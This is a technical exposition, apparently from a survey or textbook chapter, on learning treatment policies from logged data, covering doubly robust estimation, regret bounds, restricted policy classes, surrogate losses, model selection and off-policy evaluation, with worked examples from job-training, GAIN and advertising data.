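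The error must be this small for every policy in the class, because the learner searches the whole class for the highest estimate. A policy determines only whether each person's score is added or subtracted. No choice of signs can make the total bias larger than it would be if the biases in all contexts had the same sign, so a single limit applies to every policy. Athey and Wager doubt that other efficient ways of estimating one policy's value would always have this property.

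### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can learn the noise in the records used to fit it. In the extreme case, it memorises every logged outcome, so the prediction errors are all zero, the correction disappears, and the scores depend entirely on a bad model.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the log into, say, ten equal parts, fits both models on nine and uses them to calculate scores for the people in the tenth. Repeating this for each part gives everyone a score from models fitted without their own record. The analyst can then use almost any prediction method, including random forests and neural networks, provided that its errors shrink fast enough as the log grows.

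Cross-fitting keeps the models from overfitting, but the policy can still overfit the scores because the learner uses all of them to choose it. The VC dimension limits this second kind of overfitting. The estimated value of the chosen policy is still likely to be too high, so a fair evaluation needs records that were not used to choose it.

### Athey and Wager's theorem

Athey and Wager keep the assumptions of no hidden confounding and overlap for this setting. They also assume that the product of the two models' typical errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, and they let the VC dimension grow with the log, but more slowly than √n. Then, except when the treatment effects are exceptionally large relative to the noise, the expected regret against the best policy in the class is, in the limit, at most

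60 · √(d · S/n),

where S is the variance of one person's term in the estimate for the best policy.

Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound has M/τ in place of √S, so it depends on the largest possible term rather than the typical one. Suppose earnings lie between $0 and $60,000 and vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of $15,000, and the effects of training are small. With a two-thirds lottery, √S is about $32,000, while M/τ is $180,000. Athey and Wager show that the ratio of M/τ to √S can be arbitrarily large in other problems. For effects that shrink like 1/√n, they also prove a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound. The two bounds differ by a constant factor of less than 200.

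Unlike Kitagawa and Tetenov's theorem, this one is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the log grows without limit, so it does not establish how many records are enough. *Efficient Policy Learning*, an earlier draft of the paper (Athey and Wager, 2019), gives an example of how abruptly performance can change with the number of records. In a simulation, treatment helped when two variables had the same sign and harmed when they had opposite signs. A tree with two levels of yes-or-no questions can express the first-best policy exactly, but the learned trees consistently had the right splits only once the log reached somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 records.

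Both theorems also require software that finds the best policy in the class, or one very close to it. The search is hard because the estimate jumps whenever a small change in the policy moves someone from one action to the other. Athey and Wager used a program that searches for the best shallow tree. They warn that their results do not cover faster methods that solve only an approximate version of the problem.

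### California's GAIN programme

Athey and Wager applied their method to Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that offered welfare recipients education and help finding work. Four counties had run randomised trials that included 19,170 people in total. The outcome was average quarterly income over the following nine years, and the data included 28 variables, such as education and earlier earnings.

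The counties had treated between 50% and 86% of their participants, and average income without the programme varied between $640 and $1,040 a quarter. Athey and Wager pooled the data and hid which county each person came from, which created confounding that they knew how to correct. The raw difference in average income between treated and untreated people was $208 a quarter. The doubly robust estimate was $141, close to the $146 they obtained with the true propensities in each county. The 28 variables were enough to remove most of the bias in this case.

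They then looked for a policy, assuming that treatment cost $140 per person per quarter. This is about the average benefit, so treating everyone would gain little, and a policy could do well only by choosing the right people. The policy classes were decision trees with one or two levels of questions. The models that produced the scores used race, age and gender because these variables helped to remove confounding, but the trees could not use them.

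The table shows the estimated gain per person per quarter, after costs, compared with tossing a coin for each person. Athey and Wager report twice these amounts because they compare each policy with its exact opposite. They evaluated each method by tenfold cross-validation, learning a policy from nine tenths of the data and scoring it on the rest.

| Method | Gain with estimated propensities ($) | Gain with true propensities ($) |
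|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone whose predicted benefit exceeds the cost | 38.50 | 31.50 |
| Inverse propensity, one-level tree | 32.50 | 24.00 |
| Inverse propensity, two-level tree | 21.50 | 14.50 |
| Doubly robust, one-level tree | 34.00 | 25.00 |
| Doubly robust, two-level tree | 45.50 | 40.00 |
| Standard error of each figure | 13.00 | 14.00 |

The two-level doubly robust tree had the highest estimate, and Athey and Wager preferred it. With true propensities, its gain is almost three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that it beats a coin toss. The evidence that it beats the other methods is weaker, because its lead over the one-level doubly robust tree is only $15, about the standard error of either estimate. Both columns rank the methods in the same order, but they come from the same people and outcomes, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

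The two-level tree also did at least as well as the first method in the table, which can treat any combination of people. This does not show that restricting the class caused no loss, because the unrestricted policy relies on noisy predictions of individual benefits and so may fall well short of the first-best policy.

### Allowing for hidden confounding

Athey and Wager's combination of doubly robust scores and a class with limited VC dimension also works with other objectives. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption of no hidden confounding by allowing an unrecorded factor, such as motivation, to multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment by at most Λ. A Λ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2, someone whose recorded context suggests a 50% chance of treatment could have had any chance between one third and two thirds.

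The log then gives only a range for each average outcome. Suppose half of a group took part in training, and equal numbers of them later earned about $6,000, $15,000 and $24,000, an average of $15,000. The other half might have earned less if trained. With a Λ of 2, the worst case gives the lowest third of outcomes a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of one half, so the untrained half would have averaged $10,500 if trained. The worst-case average for training everyone is therefore $12,750.

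Jin and colleagues offer two objectives based on such ranges, the policy's worst-case value and its worst-case improvement over treating no one. Suppose a group's average earnings could be anywhere from $14,000 to $18,000 with training and from $12,000 to $15,000 without it. An unrestricted policy would train the group under the first objective, because $14,000 exceeds $12,000, but not under the second, because training could lower average earnings from $15,000 to $14,000.

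Jin and colleagues use cross-fitted doubly robust scores for both objectives and require the VC dimension to grow more slowly than √n. They prove asymptotic regret bounds that hold even when the underlying models converge at the slower rates typical of machine learning. The benchmark is the policy in the class with the best worst case. If the confounding is milder than Λ allows, a policy can be close to this benchmark and still have much lower true value than another policy in the class.

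Λ cannot be determined from the log, so someone has to choose it. One way is to leave out each recorded variable in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden factor would change them by about as much.

The choice can greatly change who is recommended for treatment. In the JTPA study, eligibility for training was random, but participation was not. Athey and Wager's method, which assumes no hidden confounding, recommends training for nearly everyone. As Λ rises, the robust method's recommendations concentrate on people with more education and lower prior earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method recommends enrolling no children, while the robust method favours those from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. Because the robust method compares worst cases, it can recommend enrolment even when the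 estimated effect is negative, so its recommendation is not evidence that Head Start helps these children.

### Outcomes without a numerical scale

Some outcomes have an order but no natural units, such as health on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Suppose a treatment moves one person from poor to fair health and another from excellent to very good. The average effect is zero if all steps are equal, but positive if the step from poor to fair is worth twice as much as the others. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, drop the assumption that outcomes have meaningful numerical values, but still assume no hidden confounding.

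Their objective depends on whether treatment leaves a person strictly better off. The organisation sets a gain for treating someone who benefits and a loss for treating someone who does not. If the gain and loss are equal, it should treat people whose probability of benefit is above one half. If the loss is one third of the gain, the threshold is one quarter.

This probability cannot be learned even from a randomised trial, because it depends on both of a person's potential outcomes. If half of people are healthy with treatment and half are healthy without it, the treatment may have changed nothing, or it may have helped half of them and harmed the other half. The probability of benefit could therefore be anywhere from zero to one half. Zhang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret over all the probabilities that fit the data. If the class of rules is unrestricted, this means comparing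 the midpoint of the range, here one quarter, with the threshold.

Their bound compares the learned policy's worst-case regret with the lowest in the class. Apart from a negligible remainder, it has four parts:

- a term of order √(d/n) for the search over policies;
- the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models, as in Athey and Wager's analysis;
- an error from replacing the objective, which has sharp corners, with a smooth approximation;
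- the squared error of the outcome model, multiplied by a number β that sets how closely the approximation follows the corners.

A larger β reduces the third term but increases the fourth. A simpler policy class reduces only the first.

In simulations, the doubly robust correction accounted for most of the improvement over simpler methods, and smoothing made little difference. With 5,000 records and very accurate models, the uncorrected methods had lower regret, because the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias.

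Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to 8,319 Americans with retirement accounts, to decide who should hold one through their employer to improve self-reported health. The policy recommended an employer account for about 80% of people at a threshold of 0.25 but only about 50% at 0.30, so a small change in how the organisation weighs benefit against harm changed the recommendation for nearly a third of the sample.

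## What a restricted class excludes, and how to choose its size

The bound for welfare maximisation compares the learned policy with the best one in its class, so it does not limit how far both fall short of the first-best policy. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, proved that a policy which ignores the log can have the smallest worst-case regret against the first-best policy. With a continuous variable such as exact prior earnings, that regret does not shrink as the number of records grows.

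### Why more data may not help

As a simplified example, suppose there are k equally common contexts and two actions, and in each context one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, with no noise. One record is enough to identify the better action in its context, but it provides no evidence about the other contexts, because any pattern of better actions across contexts is possible.

When a context is missing from the log, any method's regret in that context averages ½ over the patterns, by the same argument as for the no-free-lunch theorem. The probability that all n records miss a given context is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so for at least one pattern the expected regret is at least ½·(1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

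| Number of contexts | Worst-case regret is at least, with 9,223 records | The same, with 922,300 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | under 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.20 |
| Continuous variable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, tossing a coin for each person has a regret of at most 0.5. With a continuous variable, therefore, no method has a lower worst-case regret than tossing a coin, which ignores the logged data.

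This is partly a criticism of worst-case regret as a criterion. The coin toss makes no use of the log even when the effects are simple, whereas many other methods do well on any fixed distribution if the log is long enough. Stoye later called the result "pathological".

*Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) lists two solutions, one of which is to assume something about how effects vary with the context. Suppose the context variable runs from 0 to 1 and the effect of treatment changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit. An analyst can then sort people into bins of width h. Within a bin, the effect varies by at most L·h, and the noise in the average is roughly 1/√(nh), where n is the sample size. The width that best balances the two shrinks like n^(−1/3). The regret against the first-best policy shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data.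 *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) instead limits the variable's total influence on outcomes. If that influence is small enough, the method with the lowest worst-case regret is the one that would be best if the variable did not exist.

The other option is to restrict the policy class and measure regret against the best policy in it. This changes the benchmark but doesn't make the effects any less irregular. If the better action alternates between neighbouring contexts, a threshold policy is right about half the time. As the log grows, the learned threshold policy's regret still goes to zero against the best threshold policy but stays near 0.5 against the first-best policy.

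### Two examples with three groups

The same loss occurs in much smaller problems, such as one with three equally sized groups, ordered by years of schooling, where each policy sets a single cut-off and treats everyone on one side of it. The table gives the average gain per person, compared with treating nobody, for two sets of treatment effects.

| People treated | Gain if the effects are 1, −1, 1 | Gain if the effects are 1, 1, −10 |
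|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Groups 2 and 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Group 3 | 1/3 | −10/3 |
| Everybody | 1/3 | −8/3 |
| Groups 1 and 3 (needs two cut-offs) | 2/3 | −3 |

With effects of 1, −1 and 1, the first-best policy treats the two outer groups and gains 2/3. However many records the log holds, no policy with a single cut-off gains more than 1/3, which is also the gain from treating everybody. An analyst who considered only single cut-offs would conclude that selecting people by schooling doesn't help, even though treating only the outer groups would double the gain.

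With effects of 1, 1 and −10, a single cut-off is all that the first-best policy needs, since it treats groups 1 and 2. But suppose the analyst uses the direct method and models the effect as a straight line in the group number. With unlimited data, least squares gives a line that falls by 5.5 from each group to the next, with these values:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 1 | −10 |
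| Fitted effect | 2.83 | −2.67 | −8.17 |

Under the fitted model, only group 1 should be treated, which gives a gain of 1/3 instead of 2/3. The line's value at group 2 is the average of the three effects, so it is negative whenever the harm to group 3 exceeds 2. Group 2 is then left untreated because of a harm that does not affect it.

Both analysts end up with a single cut-off, because a straight line crosses zero at most once. Their policies therefore come from the same class, which here contains the first-best policy, so the loss comes entirely from the restriction on the reward model. Restricting the policies limits what the organisation may do, and restricting the model limits what the analyst can conclude about the effects. Either restriction can cause a loss when the other causes none.

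### When convenient losses choose badly

A similar problem can arise without any model of rewards. The estimated value of a policy jumps whenever the boundary passes a person, which makes an exact search slow. Most classification software avoids the jumps by giving each person a score f(x), treating those who score zero or more, and minimising a convex penalty on the scores, called a surrogate loss. Let y be 1 for a record that counts in favour of treatment and −1 for a record that counts against it. The exponential loss, used in the AdaBoost algorithm, is exp(−y·f(x)), and the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). For policy learning, the software multiplies each record's loss by its inverse propensity weight.

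If the class contains the first-best policy and the scores can take any form, minimising either loss leads to that policy as the log grows, because the best score in each context has the right sign. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) studies the case where the class excludes the first-best policy. The learner must then accept a mistake in one group to avoid a mistake in another, so the loss has to weigh the two mistakes correctly.

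Suppose a clinic's patients fall into four age groups of equal size, and its log covers a period when a fair lottery decided who got a drug. In the youngest and oldest groups, 90% recover with the drug and 10% without it. In the two middle groups, 25% recover with it and 75% without it. The clinic may only set a minimum age for the drug. The table shows each policy's gain in the recovery rate and the lowest loss achievable with scores that produce that policy.

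| Groups treated | Gain per person | Exponential loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.15 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.05 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.867 | 0.675 |
| 4 only | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.550 |
| None | 0 | 0.933 | 0.750 |

The best permitted policy treats only the oldest group, but the exponential loss is lowest for treating everyone, and more data would not change that. A wrong decision loses 0.8 recoveries per person in the youngest group and 0.5 in each middle group, a ratio of 1.6. The same mistakes add 0.40 and 0.13 to the exponential loss, a ratio of about three, so the loss gives too much weight to mistakes in the youngest group. The hinge loss has the correct ratio of 1.6, and in this example it always equals 0.75 minus the gain.

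Kitagawa and colleagues proved that, among surrogate losses that find the first-best policy when the policy class is unrestricted, only the hinge loss and its equivalents rank all policies correctly for every distribution. The exponential, logistic and quadratic losses can all rank policies incorrectly.

Even the hinge loss is safe only if the scores are flexible enough. Suppose the score in the clinic's software must also be a straight line that never falls with age and stays between −1 and 1. Such lines can express every minimum-age policy, but the hinge loss is now lowest for a constant score of 1, which treats everyone. A score of −1 below a cut-off age and 1 above it would require a step, which a straight line cannot have.

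Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out. First, cutting any permitted score at any level, not only at zero, must give a permitted policy. Second, for every permitted policy, the permitted scores must include the function that equals 1 for the people the policy treats and −1 for everyone else. The set of all scores that never fall with age meets both conditions. Minimising the hinge loss over that set is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

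However, the solution must be exact. In one of their examples, two groups are equally common and only group 1 should be treated, but a permitted policy can treat group 1 only if it also treats group 2. The best permitted policies treat everyone or no one, and are right for half of the people. Scores of −0.01 for group 1 and 0.01 for group 2 have a hinge loss of 1.01, barely above the minimum of 1, but the resulting policy treats only group 2, which is wrong for everyone.

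### Penalised welfare maximisation

An organisation that is free to choose its class has to decide how large to make it. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, by the economists Eric Mbakop and Max Tabord-Meehan, proposes a method called penalised welfare maximisation:

1. Fix a nested series of classes before looking at the data, such as cut-off policies that may use no variables, one variable, two variables and so on.
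2. In each class, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
3. From the estimate for class number k, subtract a penalty Cₖ and a small extra term, √(k/n).
4. Choose the policy with the highest result.

The penalty must cover the amount by which the highest estimated value in a class is likely to exceed the true value of the policy that achieved it. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan offer two versions. One is the Rademacher penalty, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. The analyst gives each person's weighted reward a random sign and finds the policy in the class that scores highest on the scrambled data. The penalty is twice the average of this score over many repetitions. This method uses the whole log for learning, but it requires a slow search for every repetition in every class.

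The holdout penalty is simpler. The analyst learns each class's policy on, say, three quarters of the log, estimates its value there, and then estimates it again on the remaining quarter. The penalty is the drop from the first estimate to the second. Subtracting it from the first estimate leaves the second, so apart from the small extra term, the method picks the class whose policy has the highest estimated value on records not used to learn it. Neither penalty requires the analyst to know the VC dimension of any class.

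The guarantee takes the form of an oracle inequality, a bound that compares a method with what someone who already knew the best setting could have achieved. The benchmark is the best policy in the largest class that the organisation would consider, and the approximation error of class k is its shortfall from that benchmark:

expected regret ≤ the minimum over k of [expected Cₖ + approximation error of class k + √(k/n)] + c/√n,

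where c is a constant that depends on the range of outcomes and the overlap. With either penalty, the expected value of Cₖ is at most a constant times (M/τ)·√(dₖ/n), where dₖ is the VC dimension of class k, M the width of the range of outcomes and τ the floor on the propensities.

The proof resembles the one for counterfactual risk minimisation:

1. The chosen policy's true value is unlikely to be far below its penalised score, because the penalty covers the overestimate. The term √(k/n) makes this hold for all classes at once, even if the series is infinite.
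2. The chosen policy's penalised score is at least as high as that of the winner in any class k.
3. The winner in class k has an estimate at least as high as that of the best policy in class k, whose estimate is unbiased. So the winner's penalised score is, on average, at least the best value in class k minus the penalty and the extra term.
4. Adding the approximation error of class k gives the regret against the benchmark. This holds for every k, so it holds for the k with the smallest total.

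In the example with effects of 1, −1 and 1, a class with two cut-offs contains the first-best policy. Moving to it from a single cut-off removes an approximation error of 1/3 but increases the penalty by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. The method may therefore choose one cut-off when the log is short, but it will almost certainly choose two when the log is long enough. This choice doesn't require knowing the approximation error in advance.

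Stoye's result still applies despite the inequality. If the series of classes grows until it can approximate every policy, the benchmark becomes the first-best policy, but the approximation error may fall arbitrarily slowly. Guaranteeing a rate of convergence to that benchmark requires a bound on the approximation error, and therefore an assumption about the population.

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan work this out for policies that must admit anyone with less education and lower earnings than a person they admit. This class has infinite VC dimension when both variables are continuous. They approximate each policy's boundary with T straight segments, which gives a simpler class with a VC dimension of at most T + 2. The approximation error shrinks like 1/T if people are not too concentrated at particular values, and the estimation error grows like √(T/n). The best T therefore grows like n^(1/3),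 and the bound on regret shrinks like n^(−1/3). Kitagawa and colleagues later gave a faster rate for the same problem, log(n)/√n, by maximising over the full class directly. With v variables, where v is at least three, their rate is n^(−1/v), so halving the bound with six variables takes 64 times as much data.

The improvement may be small in practice. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan simulated a population with five variables, only two of which were relevant to who should receive treatment. Allowing cut-offs in any two of the five variables gave 6% less regret, averaged over several sample sizes, than allowing them in all five. Penalised maximisation, which chose the number of variables from the data, gave 4% less regret than allowing all five.

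### What the job-training data show

In the JTPA data, the choice of class changes the recommendation. In a 2017 version of their paper, Kitagawa and Tetenov used data on 11,204 adults and two variables, years of education and earnings in the year before the study. The reward was earnings over the next 30 months, with and without deducting $774, the average cost of an offer of training, for each person offered it.

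They tried two policy classes. A quadrant policy sets one cut-off for education and one for earnings, and a linear policy uses a straight line in those two variables to separate the people it treats from the rest. For comparison, they evaluated rules that treat everyone whose predicted gain exceeds the cost, using either a linear regression or a flexible kernel regression, which averages over people with similar education and earnings. The gains are per member of the population, compared with training nobody.

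| Policy | Share treated, no cost | Gain, no cost ($) | Share treated, with cost | Gain, with cost ($) | 95% interval, with cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | 1,157 | 100% | 385 | −259 to 1,028 |
| Best quadrant policy | 93% | 1,277 | 83% | 687 | −71 to 1,445 |
| Best linear policy | 90% | 1,408 | 90% | 712 | −107 to 1,532 |
| Linear regression | 100% | 1,157 | 96% | 466 | not reported |
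| Kernel regression | 82% | 1,867 | 69% | 1,257 | not reported |

The estimated gain in the last column is $545 per person higher for the kernel policy than for the best linear one. This gap may overstate the cost of requiring a linear policy, because Kitagawa and Tetenov estimated the gains on the same people they used to choose the policies, which favours flexible methods.

When classes are nested, the larger one contains every policy in the smaller one, so its highest estimate can never be lower, even if the extra policies are poor. Treating everyone is a special case of both the quadrant and the linear policies, so the best policy in each class had to score at least $385. Likewise, the linear regression produces a linear policy, so it could not have scored higher than the best linear policy on these data. The $246 gap between them is therefore not evidence that welfare maximisation works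 better.

The flexible policy's advantage could be largely noise. The interval for treating everyone at no cost, $513 to $1,801, implies a standard error of about $330 for the average effect. Suppose the true effect, net of cost, were zero for everyone, and an analyst split the sample into k equal groups and treated those with positive estimates. Each group's standard error would be about $330·√k. Untreated groups would count as zero, so the estimated gain would average 0.4 standard errors per group, or about $131·√k. That is $415 for ten groups and $930 for fifty, even though the true gain is zero. Kernel regression overfits less than this because it shares information between neighbouring groups, but the calculation shows that noise alone could produce an estimated gain of several hundred dollars.

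A fair comparison of classes needs records that the learner has not used. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Kitagawa and colleagues divided 9,223 people from the study into 6,917 for learning and 2,306 for evaluation. They required policies to favour people with less education and lower earnings, and they applied the $774 cost.

| Policy | Share treated | Held-out gain ($) | 95% interval ($) |
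|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | 67 | −1,425 to 1,559 |
| Learned policy | 77.7% | 626 | −618 to 1,869 |

The estimate for the learned policy is about $560 higher than the estimate for training everyone. The two policies differ only in the 22.3% of people whom the learned policy leaves out, and the two intervals together imply a standard error of about $420 for the difference. A difference of 1.3 standard errors is weak evidence that leaving these people out is better. The policy of training everyone is not learned from the data, so the fall in its estimate from $385 in the full sample to $67 here shows how much noise remains.

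With only about 2,300 people held out, this sample is too small to establish a difference of a few hundred dollars between two classes. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's method, applied to the same study with a quarter of the data held out, selected a boundary with a single kink over both a straight line and more complicated shapes. That choice is reasonable given the data, but there is no reason to think a different random split would lead to the same one. Because the selected class has the highest of several held-out estimates, its estimate is again likely to be too high, so a fair estimate of the final policy's value requires a third set of records.

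### Restrictions that do not come from statistics

Many organisations would restrict their policies even with unlimited data. Kitagawa and Tetenov left race, gender and age out of their policies for assigning training because governments usually cannot use these characteristics to decide who gets a service, even if the effects of training vary with them. They kept education and earnings partly because an office can verify both. If applicants could misreport a variable to get the treatment they wanted, the estimates from the log would no longer apply to them.

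Tetenov adds that public agencies must often explain their policies to the people affected, which rules out complicated ones. The kernel regression policy divided applicants into irregular patches, so an applicant could lose a place by having slightly more education and regain it by having more still. An agency may also be unable to defend a scheme that admits the rich but not the poor, may have only a fixed number of places, or may have to treat the same share of each racial group. For these reasons, Tetenov calls the first-best policy an unreasonable benchmark for public policies.

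That is a good argument against blaming a learning method for failing to reach a policy that nobody could adopt, but the loss remains. If the effects are 1, −1 and 1, using a single cut-off loses 1/3 per person whether the law requires it or an analyst prefers it. Sometimes a theory of the effects supports a restriction. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, for example, describe assumptions about students' ability under which the best scholarship policy asks for higher grades from students with richer parents, so a class of policies with this shape excludes nothing of value. A restriction that comes from law or politics has no such connection with the effects, and as Kitagawa and colleagues point out, it is then hard to justify assuming that the class contains the first-best policy.

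An organisation that restricts its policies for such reasons should therefore estimate and report how much value the restriction loses. It can learn a restricted and a flexible policy on one part of the log and compare their values on the rest. This comparison is more precise than two separate intervals suggest, because people whom both policies would treat alike drop out of it. The flexible policy is imperfect, so on average the difference understates how far the restricted policy falls short of the first-best one. A small difference may mean that the restriction loses little value, as appeared to be the case for the shallow trees in the GAIN data, or that the log is too short to learn a good flexible policy. The interval around the estimate helps to distinguish these two explanations.

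The figure is useful even when the restriction is not negotiable. A legislature that wants simple eligibility rules can use it to decide whether simplicity is worth $50 or $500 per applicant, but a bound on the estimation error does not measure that amount. If the analyst chose the class only for convenience, a large difference is a reason to choose a larger class.

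## Ranking candidate rules on logged data (2016 to 2026)

An organisation often has to choose among several candidate policies, learned from different classes or with different settings. Choosing the policy with the highest value estimated from the log can go wrong even when every estimate is unbiased, because an estimate may be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another.

### Estimating, ordering and selecting

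An organisation setting a budget needs an accurate estimate of one policy's value. If it is comparing candidates, it needs to know their order but may not need their values. If it is replacing a system that already works, it needs a candidate that is unlikely to do worse.

*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual measures of success. Mean squared error measures how accurate the estimated values are. Rank correlation measures how accurately the candidates are ordered, from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a reversed one. The regret of the top-ranked candidate is how far its true value falls below the best candidate's.

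These measures can disagree, as they do for the two estimation methods in this invented example.

| | True value | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Policy B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Policy C | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |
| Regret of the top-ranked policy | | 0 | 0.04 |

Method 1 overestimates every value by 0.10, so its mean squared error is about 17 times that of Method 2. It still ranks the candidates correctly, because an error common to all of them cancels out of every comparison. Method 2's errors are small, but they reverse the ranking. An organisation that chose its estimation method by mean squared error would therefore use Method 2 and select the worst policy.

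### Comparing two policies on the same records

Errors also cancel when two policies mostly agree. For policies π and ρ, the difference between the inverse propensity estimates is

V̂(π) − V̂(ρ) = (1/n) · Σ (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) − ρ(aᵢ|xᵢ)) · rᵢ/pᵢ.

Suppose each policy picks one action per context, and let D be the share of people for whom they pick different actions.

1. If the policies agree on a person, the term is zero, whatever the reward.
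2. If they disagree, the term is r/p when the log contains π's action, −r/p when it contains ρ's, and zero otherwise. Its expected square is E[r(π)²]/p(π) + E[r(ρ)²]/p(ρ), where p(π) and p(ρ) are the propensities of the two actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and propensities of at least τ, this is at most 2/τ.
3. The variance of one term is therefore at most 2D/τ, and the standard error of the difference is at most √(2D/(τn)).

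Suppose a log has 10,000 records, with a coin toss choosing between two actions in each, and rewards are 0 or 1. Policies π and ρ choose different actions for 10% of people. For those people, π's action succeeds 60% of the time and ρ's 40%. For everyone else, the chance of success is 50%.

| | True value | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.51 | 0.493 to 0.527 |
| Policy ρ | 0.49 | 0.473 to 0.507 |
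| Difference | 0.02 | 0.011 to 0.029 |

The separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is clearly above zero. The expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 1,900 records, whereas the separate intervals typically stop overlapping at about 29,000. Part of this gap exists because requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary, but a proper test on two independent logs would still need about 14,000 records in each.

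Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, start from the fact that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The estimated difference in value between rules π and ρ therefore has lower variance than the estimate of π's value alone if the variance of ρ's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates.

Pairing can also increase the variance of the estimated difference. If two policies never agree, a record that raises one estimate adds nothing to the other, so with positive rewards the estimates are negatively correlated. In the coin-toss log, the difference between two such policies with values of 0.5 would have a variance of 2 per record, compared with 1.5 if the estimates were independent. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward reduces the variance from 2 to 1. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that the best constant to subtract is a weighted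 average of the rewards, with weights equal to the squared difference between the policies' inverse propensity weights. Subtracting a constant fixed in advance doesn't bias the estimated difference, because both policies have an expected average weight of 1.

In simulations with 5 to 15 actions and between 800 and 1.6 million records, paired intervals detected the difference between two policies more often than separate ones did. In another simulation, with continuous actions and a true difference of 0.005, the separate intervals overlapped in every setting.

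Jeunen and Ustimenko also used the paired estimate to learn policies for a short-video platform, and tested them live against the existing system for two weeks. The policy learned by maximising a lower bound on its value improved the target metric by 0.04% to 0.27% (95% interval). The policy learned by maximising a lower bound on its advantage over the existing policy improved it by 0.14% to 0.32%. This is only weak evidence that the paired objective leads to better policies, because the intervals overlap and come from separate tests, with 6.4 and 14.8 million users.

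### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Even if every candidate's estimate is unbiased, the highest one is not. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, give a short proof:

1. In every log, the winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the candidate with the highest true value.
2. That candidate's estimate is unbiased, so the winner's estimate is, on average, at least the highest true value.
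3. The winner's own true value cannot exceed the highest true value.

If ten candidates have equal values and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.01, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.015 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the bias is 0.032.

This bias need not affect the choice if all the estimates are equally precise, because the candidate with the highest estimate may still be the best guess. Unequal precision can change which candidate is chosen, as in the earlier example with 100 noisy policies. Saito and Nomura cite a 2018 result by Shayan Doroudi, Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill that inverse propensity estimates can rank the worse of two policies higher more than half the time.

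For example, suppose one action has a propensity of 0.001 and always earns 0.9, while the common action always earns 0.5. A log of 500 records has a 61% chance of not containing the rare action. The policy that always takes the rare action then has an estimate of zero and ranks below the policy that always takes the common one, even though it is better. In the other 39% of logs, its estimate is at least 1.8. The average of its estimates over all logs is the correct 0.9.

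Sample splitting removes the bias from the estimate of the winning rule's value, because the data used for the estimate played no role in the choice. The analyst learns the candidate rules on one part of the log, chooses between them on a second and estimates the winner's value on a third.

Splitting the log into three equal parts makes the standard error of the final estimate √3, or about 1.7, times as large as it would be with the whole log, and leaves only a third of the data for learning the candidates. Splitting may reveal a bad choice but does not correct it. If the analyst dislikes the final estimate and goes back to try more candidates, the third part is then also used for choosing, and the bias returns.

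### The Criteo test-bed

Lefortier and colleagues used a three-way split to compare learning methods on Criteo's advertising log. For each banner, Criteo's system had drawn products one at a time, with probabilities proportional to a score, from a pool up to about ten times as large as the number shown. It recorded the propensity of the whole selection. To save space, they kept every banner that received a click but only a random 10% of the rest, so each unclicked banner they kept counts ten times in the estimates.

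They first checked whether the log could support a comparison. For banners with one product, the average inverse propensity was 12 and the largest was 536,000. For banners with six products, the average was 3.5 billion. They then evaluated mixtures of the logging policy and uniformly random choice. As the mixtures became more random, the intervals widened and the average weight fell further below its expected value of 1.

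The results for five-product banners show how badly this can affect a ranking. The logging policy received 126 clicks per 10,000 banners. For random choice, the plain weighted estimate was 59 and the self-normalised estimate was 157. Depending on the estimator, random choice therefore appears either less than half as good as the logging policy or about 25% better.

Lefortier and colleagues therefore limited the comparison of learning methods to the 21 million one-product banners. All the methods learned linear scoring rules. The researchers chose the settings using the plain weighted estimate on the second third of the data. The table shows estimates from the last third.

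| Policy | Clicks per 10,000 banners | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 | 42.6 to 46.8 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 | 53.3 to 53.8 |
| Reward prediction | 48.4 | 45.1 to 51.6 |
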